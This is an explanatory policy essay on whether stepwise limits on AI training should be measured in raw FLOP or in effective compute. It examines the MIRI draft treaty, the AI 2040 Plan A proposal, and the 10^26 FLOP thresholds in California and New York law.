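# Raw FLOP or effective compute: choosing the unit for stepwise increases in AI training

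## What a compute step measures and what effective compute adds

A training run is the computation that turns an AI model from arbitrary numbers into a system that can write text, produce code or answer questions. Developers and regulators usually measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that computers store with a movable decimal point. The largest language models have taken well over 10^25 FLOP to train.

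Some proposals for slowing AI development would halt frontier training (the training of the most capable models) and then let it grow again in stages. Each stage permits one increase, called an *escalation step*. A *gate* comes before the next step and consists of an evaluation of the models so far and a decision on whether to continue.

The size of a step depends on the unit in which the rule states it. Permission to use four times as many FLOP specifies a definite amount of arithmetic. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of each FLOP, so the same permission can allow a modest improvement one year and a much larger one the next. *Effective compute* is the usual attempt to combine the increase in FLOP and the gains in efficiency into one number.

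### Counting the FLOP in a training run

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's development and use into four stages: design, training, enhancement and deployment. In design, engineers decide the network's structure and choose the data. In training, now usually called pretraining, the model receives a huge body of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. After every batch of text, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Enhancement, or post-training, trains the pretrained model further on worked examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. In deployment, people use the finished model, and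 each use is called *inference*.

A FLOP count is the total number of floating-point operations in a training run. Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which is a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled.

One way to get the total starts from the design. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token,

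C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the raw compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the same approximation. The 6 has a simple origin. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, which makes 2, and working backwards through the network to find the adjustments takes about 4 more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. (Many current models activate only some of their parameters for any one token. For these, N is the number active.)

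The other way starts from the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, which could execute 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. This figure does not account for utilisation, the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP would occupy about 6,200 A100s for 90 days.

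No official standard governs any of this. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a survey of training methods, notes that the FLOP has no formal, universal definition and that FLOP counts leave out memory access and communication between chips. For a rule about steps, the more troublesome ambiguity is which computation to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset) usually took around 1 per cent as much compute and no scaling law covered it. The recitals of the EU AI Act also include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The choice hardly mattered in 2024, because pretraining compute was growing about fourfold a year. It matters more now that reinforcement learning is a large part of how developers improve their best models.

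### A restart in steps

Suppose a halt caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP. A stepwise rule might then allow runs of up to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers train at the new limit, evaluators examine the results, and if the next step is approved, the limit rises to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

The closest proposal to such a rule from a frontier company is in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), which suggests a shared measure of progress on which developers could base common limits. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, from Anthropic (Kaplan, 2026), describes the idea as each lab committing not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. This combines a step with a gate, but Pachocki's unit is prediction error, not FLOP.

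Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, proposes testing models during a training run. Whenever algorithms or data have improved, developers should start with much less compute than the last frontier model used, pause at perhaps 10^19 FLOP, and test. If the new model is already much better than the old frontier model, they should stop. Hillebrandt's reason is that developers can measure added compute precisely, but the gains from better algorithms and data vary considerably more. This is also the basic problem with defining steps in raw FLOP.

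### What extra FLOP buy

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, before post-training, predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over every token in a held-out text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perfect prediction gives a loss of zero. Perplexity expresses the same measure as e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

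For a fixed training method, loss falls with compute along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. In outline:

L(C) = L∞ + k × C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is not fully predictable, and researchers fit k and α to the results of smaller runs. The shape of the curve explains why proposals state steps as multiples. Each multiplication of C by the same factor removes the same fraction of the loss above L∞. With α = 0.1, to take a round number, every 4× step removes about 13 per cent of it, whether the step starts from 10^22 FLOP or from 10^26. (All this assumes that developers keep parameters and data in the right proportion as they scale up.)

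People propose halts because of risk, not loss. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these links is tight. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Even so, the jumps may matter for a gate, because evaluators often want to know whether a model can do a dangerous task exactly right.

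### Effective compute

A scaling law holds for one method. Change the method and the curve moves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, explains effective compute with a picture of this movement. Draw capability against training compute for an old method, then for a better one. The better method's line lies further left, because it reaches every level of capability with fewer FLOP, and the horizontal distance between the lines is the efficiency gain. Hence

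E = A × C

where C is raw compute, A the efficiency factor and E effective compute. If a new method reaches with 10^25 FLOP a loss for which the old one would have needed 5 × 10^25, then A is 5 and the run's effective compute is 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A is defined only relative to a reference method, a scale and a measure of performance. *GATE* sets it at 1 for 2025, the start of its simulations. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool, starts from "physical FLOP" and adjusts them for algorithmic progress since its baseline. Heim and Koessler use the phrase "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss", but the same model may have a quite different multiple if performance is measured by a mathematics benchmark instead. Scale matters because one method's efficiency advantage over another can change with the amount of compute. In one experiment that Epoch AI discusses,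 a modern Transformer (the architecture behind current language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments rose 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018, the product of a 300,000-fold increase in raw compute and a 25-fold gain in efficiency. That is about 8× per year from raw compute and 1.7× from efficiency, so a rule in raw FLOP would have caught most of the growth in that period.

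Better architectures and better optimisers (the procedures that adjust the parameters) raise A, but better data may matter more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's public model recipe with each year's public text collection, trained small models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the data improvements from 2019 to 2025 were worth a factor of 12.0 and the model improvements a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han doubt that this split holds for large models, which have the capacity to absorb mediocre text that would take up too much of a small model's capacity. They also think that much architecture research served instead to keep very large runs from breaking down. This complicates the formula because an invention that makes a run of 10^26 FLOP possible raises the C that developers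 can use, but may hardly affect an A measured at 10^19 FLOP.

Post-training also raises A. Heim and Koessler cite estimates of a gain equivalent to 5 to 20 times the training compute, so measuring a model before post-training can give a very different result from measuring it after.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is hard to fit into the definition. DistilBERT, an early example in Epoch AI's essay, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. That looks like an A of more than 30 only if one leaves out the teacher's FLOP. Distillation also doesn't give a developer whose largest run is 10^25 FLOP access to capabilities beyond what that run can reach. It makes existing capabilities available with less compute, which raises a different concern from a jump in capabilities at the frontier.

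Some capability comes from inference compute, which C doesn't count. A finished model often does better on hard tasks when it can generate more text before it answers or work for longer as an agent. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the usual caps on agents' compute in a test changed the models' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the apparent speed of progress. If evaluators at a gate test under a tight cap, they could pass a model that performs well beyond the tested level when a user gives it more compute.

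### One step in two units

Effective compute grows each year by the growth in A multiplied by the growth in C. A rule might let raw compute rise 4× a year, close to the historical pace. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, quotes three estimates of growth in A near 3× or 4× a year. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of around 10× including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×.

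| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective size of a 4× raw step | Change in raw allowance that holds the step at 4× effective |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8× | 2× |
| 3× | 12× | 1.33× |
| 10× | 40× | 0.4× |
| 50× | 200× | 0.08× |

With gains of 3× a year, a 4× step in raw compute is a 12× step in effective compute, and with gains of 10× it is a 40× step. The right-hand column shows the raw limit that would hold the yearly step at 4× effective, starting from 10^26 FLOP. If gains are 3×, regulators could raise the limit to 1.33 × 10^26. If gains are 10×, they would have to cut it to 4 × 10^25, which would forbid a developer to repeat last year's largest run even though the rule is meant to let training grow.

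Over three years, yearly steps of 4× multiply raw compute by 64, but they multiply effective compute by 1,728 if efficiency grows 3× a year and by 64,000 if it grows 10×. A wrong estimate of efficiency growth can also make a step much larger than intended. An office that wants to limit effective compute to a 4× step and assumes 3× efficiency growth would let raw compute rise by a third. If efficiency actually grows 10×, effective compute would rise about 13× instead of the intended 4×.

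Efficiency also improves over time, even when no one takes a step. If a halt lasts two years while research on algorithms and data continues to raise efficiency by 3× a year, the first run afterwards is a 9× step in effective compute, even at the old FLOP limit. At 10× a year, it is a 100× step.

A might not keep growing at that pace if C were frozen. Epoch AI argues that much of the measured gain came from a few inventions that help more at larger scale. If so, freezing C would slow A too. But in the same essay, Epoch AI observes that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause. A may also have a ceiling, which *GATE* puts at 100,000 times the 2025 level. A would reach it in five years if it grew 10× a year, and in a little over ten if it grew 3× a year.

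The pace can change abruptly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Loss alone cannot show how much of that came from C and how much from A. If a good part came from A, a conversion factor that officials fixed in 2025 would already be highly inaccurate.

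### Four tests for a unit

Heim and Koessler compared possible units for regulation by asking, among other things, how well each tracks risk, how early developers can know it, whether outsiders can verify it and how easily a company can get round it. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets similar conditions for a limit on the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. Restricting the quantity should substantially slow progress, even when companies relabel their work to escape the limit, and experts should mostly agree on what counts. A rule about steps needs a unit that tracks capability, that developers know before training, that outsiders can check, and that companies can't easily get round.

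Raw FLOP are weakest at tracking capability, for the reasons in the worked example. Effective compute tracks capability as well as the performance measure it is based on. Heim and Koessler therefore conclude that a version based on loss is only as good as training compute. This understates its value for stepwise increases, because a better method developed between two gates a year apart lowers the loss without changing the FLOP count. Loss and FLOP give much the same information only when comparing models trained with the same method at the same time.

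A rule has to permit or forbid a run before it starts, so the quantity it limits must be known in advance. C can be calculated from the planned number of parameters and tokens, but to measure A, someone has to train the model and compare it with the reference. Developers can extrapolate A from small runs, as Hillebrandt's early pauses would require, but a method's advantage at small scale is an uncertain guide to its advantage at large scale. Epoch AI's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small runs and disappoint in big ones.

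Outsiders can check raw compute because it leaves physical traces, and a cloud provider can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design. To confirm A, the algorithmic efficiency multiplier in effective compute, an inspector would need to see the developer's methods, which are among its most valuable secrets.

Heim and Koessler think raw compute is hard to game, since with fixed algorithms a developer who uses less of it gets a weaker model. They class better algorithms as natural progress, not evasion. A cap on raw FLOP blurs that distinction, because it gives every developer a reason to move money and staff from compute to algorithms. Other units, such as pre-training perplexity, can be gamed more crudely. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, remark that a developer could surely build an extremely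 capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it is.

Heim and Koessler's own first-pass ratings, which use correlation with risk where a step rule would want capability, come out as follows.

| Unit | Tracks risk | Known before training | Outsiders can check | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | Medium | Yes | High | High |
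| Loss | Medium to high | No | Medium | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | No | Medium | Low to medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | No | Medium | Medium |

They advised regulators not to use effective compute for the time being and thought it best suited to companies' internal use. But they were choosing a filter, an easy way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and a filter that errs on the low side leads to little more than some unnecessary evaluations. A step rule uses its unit to decide how far training may go before anyone examines the model, so any error in tracking capability directly changes how large a jump in capability the rule allows.

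## A treaty cap in raw FLOP with a ban on algorithm research

A limit in raw FLOP gets looser as the efficiency factor A rises. A treaty could address this by counting something else, or it could keep counting FLOP and ban the research that raises A. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the research ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a full draft treaty with notes on each article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at every mental task) before it can be done safely.

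The United States and China would lead the coalition, and the halt would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, has a record of solving its problems over several years. The draft has no schedule for stepwise increases, but any restart would begin from its thresholds, and the draft specifies who could raise them.

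### The thresholds

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report, no approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring; listed techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

A developer who wants to train in the middle band has to show inspectors all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, on site, before it starts. The coalition's technical staff can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities look worrying. They can also exempt safe activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 FLOP.

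"Post-training" here includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. No treaty can stop people from using those published models, but the lower limit is meant to stop people from making large improvements to them.

Chips work faster on numbers stored with fewer bits, so a developer might switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and ask for each operation to count for less. Under the draft, inspectors count either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so the switch shortens training but doesn't allow more operations.

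### Sixteen chips for two years

Anyone could keep up to 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, without monitoring. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Larger clusters would have to be in declared facilities. Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit to fit the FLOP thresholds. They calculate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

The figure is correct on their assumptions, which are 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation. An H100 then has a peak speed of about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so

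16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

and 10^24 FLOP take about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 730 days. At 40 per cent utilisation the run would take about 910 days, and with 16-bit arithmetic, at half the speed, four years.

The post-training limit looks much weaker by the same calculation. Sixteen H100s reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, which is a normal length for a training run. Somebody might notice a two-year run because it would be so unusual.

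### Why FLOP, and why so few

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and after training it may be too late to contain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, an essay by the same team, relies on two advantages of FLOP that Heim and Koessler also saw: developers know a model's training FLOP in advance, and outsiders can check the figure. It adds that FLOP follow the cost of training and roughly track capability, and do so better "when algorithmic progress is restricted".

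This last reason ties the choice of unit to the research ban. If A stays constant, a 4× step in raw compute is also a 4× step in effective compute, and no office has to estimate a conversion factor between the two.

The cap is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier when Scher and colleagues wrote, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a run at the cap would have cost around a million dollars. The institute wants a low cap mainly because nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. Scaling laws don't help much because they assume fixed algorithms and data. The essay compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right thing to do is brake. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists, since it obliged the naval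 powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

The low cap also leaves room for algorithms to improve before the treaty takes effect, which the institute imagines happening one to two years later. Such improvement uses up the margin quickly. If efficiency rises 3× a year, then after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP matches a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP using 2025 methods, which is already more than DeepSeek-V3 needed. If efficiency rises 10× a year, it matches a run of 10^26 FLOP.

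### Who may change the numbers

The Coalition Technical Body, a staff of specialists under a Director-General, would propose changes to the thresholds. The Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would make the final decision, and each member would have a veto. If waiting would be a security risk, the Director-General could change a FLOP threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The technical staff could test models that developers had trained within the limits, to find out whether a given number of FLOP now yields more capability than before.

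Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as a protection against pressure to relax the limits. It would provide that protection during a restart, since no escalation step could happen without the consent of both the United States and China. But rising efficiency calls for lowering the limits, and either country can prevent a lasting cut by refusing its consent for 30 days. The rule therefore does more to keep the FLOP cap from rising than to keep capability from rising under it.

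### Holding the efficiency factor still

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate they cite, 3× a year, inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, roughly two years' worth of progress. Finally, a method unlike today's deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

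Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on ways to spread a training run across unmonitored sites, on AI paradigms beyond machine learning, and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal.

The AI Technique Whitelist, a list of approved training methods, helps enforce the ban. Inspectors compare the code of every run in the middle band with the list. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developers could use algorithms from before the agreement, but a newer algorithm would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. The treaty's unit is in effect a FLOP performed with pre-agreement methods.

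If this worked, the first part of a restart would be fairly easy to judge. Three 4× steps take the limit from 10^24 to 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and developers have already trained many models in that range, so evaluators would have a good idea of what to expect at each gate. The old problem comes back when someone proposes adding a new technique to the list, because the addition would raise A, possibly by more than the 4× of a full FLOP step. The draft doesn't limit how much one addition may raise A. A careful restart would have to treat each addition as an escalation step too.

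The list has gaps even if nobody adds to it. Below 10^22 FLOP no inspector looks at the code, so only the general law against the research applies. Improvements in data are hard to catch because cleaning a collection of text doesn't require a new technique. The institute itself expects the treaty to limit these improvements only "to some extent", and in Patel and Han's small-scale experiments data contributed more than model design. Distillation also predates the treaty. Unless the technical staff keep it off the list, a developer could spend the permitted 10^24 FLOP training on the outputs of a much larger existing model, whose own training wouldn't count towards the cap.

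The ban doesn't cover prompting, because the draft's definition of training methods excludes anything that doesn't change a model's parameters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better, and they would have the technical staff watch for such methods.

### Would a compute cap slow research anyway?

Researchers need compute for their experiments, so a cap might hold A down even if the law did little else to restrict research. Barnett (2025) tried to measure this effect in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. (Barnett works at the same institute and is one of the draft's authors.) The study lists 36 pretraining innovations used by the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP of all the experiments reported in the original paper and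 noted the speed of the hardware.

Many of the innovations took little compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Sixteen H100s, at the speed calculated above, would run them in 42 minutes. Nine of the 36 innovations needed practically no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of those nine still needed a lot of hardware to test. ZeRO, which divides a model's training among many chips, was tested on a cluster with about three times the speed of the largest one the draft would leave unmonitored.

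Barnett then asked how many of the innovations various caps would have blocked. Capping total operations at the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have blocked only about half. A limit of eight H100s, half of what the draft leaves unmonitored, would also have blocked only about half. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The study may understate how much compute research needs. Papers seldom report failed experiments, and the test showing that an idea still works at large scale often comes later, in someone else's paper. The study also leaves out post-training and whatever companies keep secret. On the other hand, researchers with little compute would presumably waste less of it and look for ideas that need little. I would read the count differently if the blocked half contained most of the value, but we can't tell from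 the study, because it gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer.

The FLOP needed to develop an innovation has also grown about 2.5× a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continued, a typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028, and the draft's limits would hinder a good deal of research.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give compute a larger role. They model the time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI agents can complete, and assume that spending on compute also produces better algorithms. Because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the growth of one must be proportional to the growth of the other. If so, freezing C would largely freeze A. But many explanations fit two steady trends over the same six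 years, and the model assumes away the case that most worries the treaty's drafters, in which AI systems improve the software by themselves on a fixed stock of chips. A cap probably slows A, but it would be rash to rely on a cap to stop A.

### When the cap has to fall

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers what happens to a treaty like this if algorithm research continues. A training threshold works as long as dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless. Better algorithms undermine both conditions. First, a permitted run in a monitored facility can produce a dangerous model, so governments have to lower the threshold. Later, clusters too small for anyone to monitor are enough to train one.

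The draft's own numbers show how soon that could come. The table gives the FLOP needed to match a run of 10^24 FLOP with pre-agreement methods, and the time 16 H100s would take, at two of the rates from the previous section. (Barnett quotes estimates from 3× to 60× a year.)

| Years of continued progress | FLOP at 3× a year | Time on 16 H100s | FLOP at 10× a year | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
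| 0 | 10^24 | 730 days | 10^24 | 730 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 243 days | 10^23 | 73 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 10^22 | 7 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 10^21 | 18 hours |

If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, then after two years a run at the reporting threshold can match one at the old maximum. Regulators could shrink the permitted cluster to keep pace, but even at 3× a year it would be smaller than one H100 by the third year. In the end point Barnett describes, a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model, and limits on compute no longer work.

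Barnett thinks restraint can't last more than a few months without some restriction on research, but describes several ways such a restriction could fail. Researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A state might not let inspectors into its classified programmes, and its rivals would then have to assume the worst. If AI systems can do the research, tracking human researchers achieves little.

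That last possibility has become more pressing since the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models because they judged that, as of August 2025, these models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. A treaty signed later would leave more capable models in use, and those models could raise A inside permitted data centres without any new training run.

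### Objections to the low cap

One objection to a cap of 10^24 FLOP is that developers have already trained models with a hundred times as much and no catastrophe has followed, so the cap could be 10^26. The limit on chips could then be looser as well, because a run of that size would take 16 H100s about 200 years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute agrees that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, and that the true danger line is probably higher than the best of them. It replies that nobody knows how much higher, that tests of dangerous abilities are unreliable, and that companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would seriously help novices make biological weapons. These reasons justify a safety margin, but not 10^24 in particular, and the institute says it isn't tied to that number.

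A low cap also means forgoing useful models. The draft handles this drawback better, since people keep the models they already have and developers can apply for exemptions.

The institute has less of an answer to the complaint that small runs are hard to police. It concedes that 100,000 chips are far more noticeable than 1,000, that inspectors probably can't reliably find clusters just above the 16-chip limit, and that it gave this consideration little weight. It also admits it is gambling that 10^24 FLOP with pre-agreement methods are not enough for superintelligence, and that 10^22 FLOP are not enough even with new methods developed illegally. The low cap makes the first assumption more likely to hold, while the second depends mostly on the research ban.

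### Plan A: publish the algorithms, limit the chips

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario with a very different treaty, called Plan A. The United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' interview with the scenario's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, frontier training centres would have to publish their architectures and training methods, while data centres that serve customers would stay private.

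Plan A is meant to limit growth in A even though methods would be published. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research group Forethought, describes a pause in software progress from about 2030, while the stock of compute grows about 100× by 2033 and another 100× by 2040. Publication is supposed to help with the pause. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies have less reason to invent better methods when competitors can copy them at once, and that regulators who can see the methods can write more precise rules than a compute cap.

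Plan A doesn't use a single unit for its steps. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising the same interview, describe a pause based on capability, when AI outperforms top human experts, and a system of tradable permits that limits the growth of compute. The permits are measured in hardware. Another LessWrong commentary, *plan a by ai 2040*, quotes a ceiling of 4× annual growth in production and a 2032 cap for the United States of 5 billion H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is a measure of speed, so the permits don't limit the size of any one training run. On the assumptions behind the 730-day figure, 5 billion H100-equivalents would perform 10^24 FLOP in a fifth of a second.

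With so much hardware in place, any failure to hold A down would have enormous consequences. Plan A relies on each side being able to destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats. Forethought objects that detecting cheating might take days, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, could be over by then. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, the same failure would do less damage at first, because the draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP.

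Hidden chips are the other weak point. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A* reports the planners' estimate that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Whoever held the rest could read the best training methods in the open literature. In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) argues that this danger is closer than the planners thought, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of its models this year took no more than 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov replies that the strongest models may well have taken more, and that how close the danger is depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. A group with 10,000 hidden H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about four months. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a data centre of that size. Under their treaty, its owners would also have to discover any new methods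 themselves.

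## Frontier models trained below the 10^26 FLOP line in US law

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California and New York, these duties apply to models trained with more than 10^26 raw FLOP, though developers are allowed to exceed that threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were trained with less, including some that had advanced the frontier.

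### What counts towards 10^26

The 10^26 FLOP threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the government about models trained with more compute than that. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, uses the same threshold.

According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that a developer trained on broad data with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. FPF's *California's SB 53*, another guide, calls this cumulative compute. If pretraining took 6 × 10^25 FLOP and reinforcement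 learning another 5 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold, although neither stage does alone. A model can also cross the threshold months after its release if the developer keeps training it.

The list doesn't mention compute used for experiments, for generating synthetic data, or for a larger model whose outputs the new one learns from. A developer could therefore use far more than 10^26 FLOP to develop a model that counts as below that line.

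A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also required the training compute to have cost over $100 million. It covered some models distilled from frontier models, which would have closed one of the gaps just mentioned. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that aligned much of it with SB 53.

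SB 53 sets up a yearly review of its definitions in case they become outdated. A July 2025 draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final law, California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The department is supposed to keep the definition of "frontier model" focused on models at the frontier, while preferring definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Raw FLOP does well on those last three criteria, but has trouble keeping the definition focused on the frontier.

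### Hooker's warning and the reply to it

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in a 2024 essay that fixed compute thresholds would fail in this way. Cohere's summary of the essay for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), argues that capability depends on much besides training compute, such as cleaner data, better architectures, fine-tuning and tool use. It adds that risk is also shaped by many factors other than capability, including a model's training data and where people use it. A growing number of models well below a threshold could therefore outperform models above it and still get less oversight.

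The primer points out that Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has about 22 times as many parameters. This supports Hooker's point, but less strongly than the difference in parameters implies, because Falcon used only about five times as much training compute. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion, so by the 6 × N × D approximation Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama about 7.2 × 10^23.

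Defenders of thresholds have a good reply in Heim and Koessler's argument that compute is a filter, which only has to trigger scrutiny. The threshold can do this even if 10^26 FLOP don't make a model dangerous. If a harmless model crosses the line, its developer has to file an unnecessary report.

This reply covers only one of the two ways a filter can fail. A capable model below the line gets no second look, because only models above the line do. In 2024 that worry was fairly hypothetical for the 10^26 line, which was meant to catch the next generation of models. According to Cohere's primer, it was unlikely that any existing model had reached the thresholds then in use.

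Hooker didn't conclude that governments should ignore compute. The primer suggests thresholds that change over time, measures other than FLOP to use alongside it, and clearer rules for counting FLOP. SB 53 partly adopted the first and third suggestions by including an annual review and listing the stages whose compute counts.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people overestimate how much compute the company needs to train its Claude models. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some took considerably less. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, and expected that AI systems doing more of the algorithm research could speed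 up progress further without much larger training runs.

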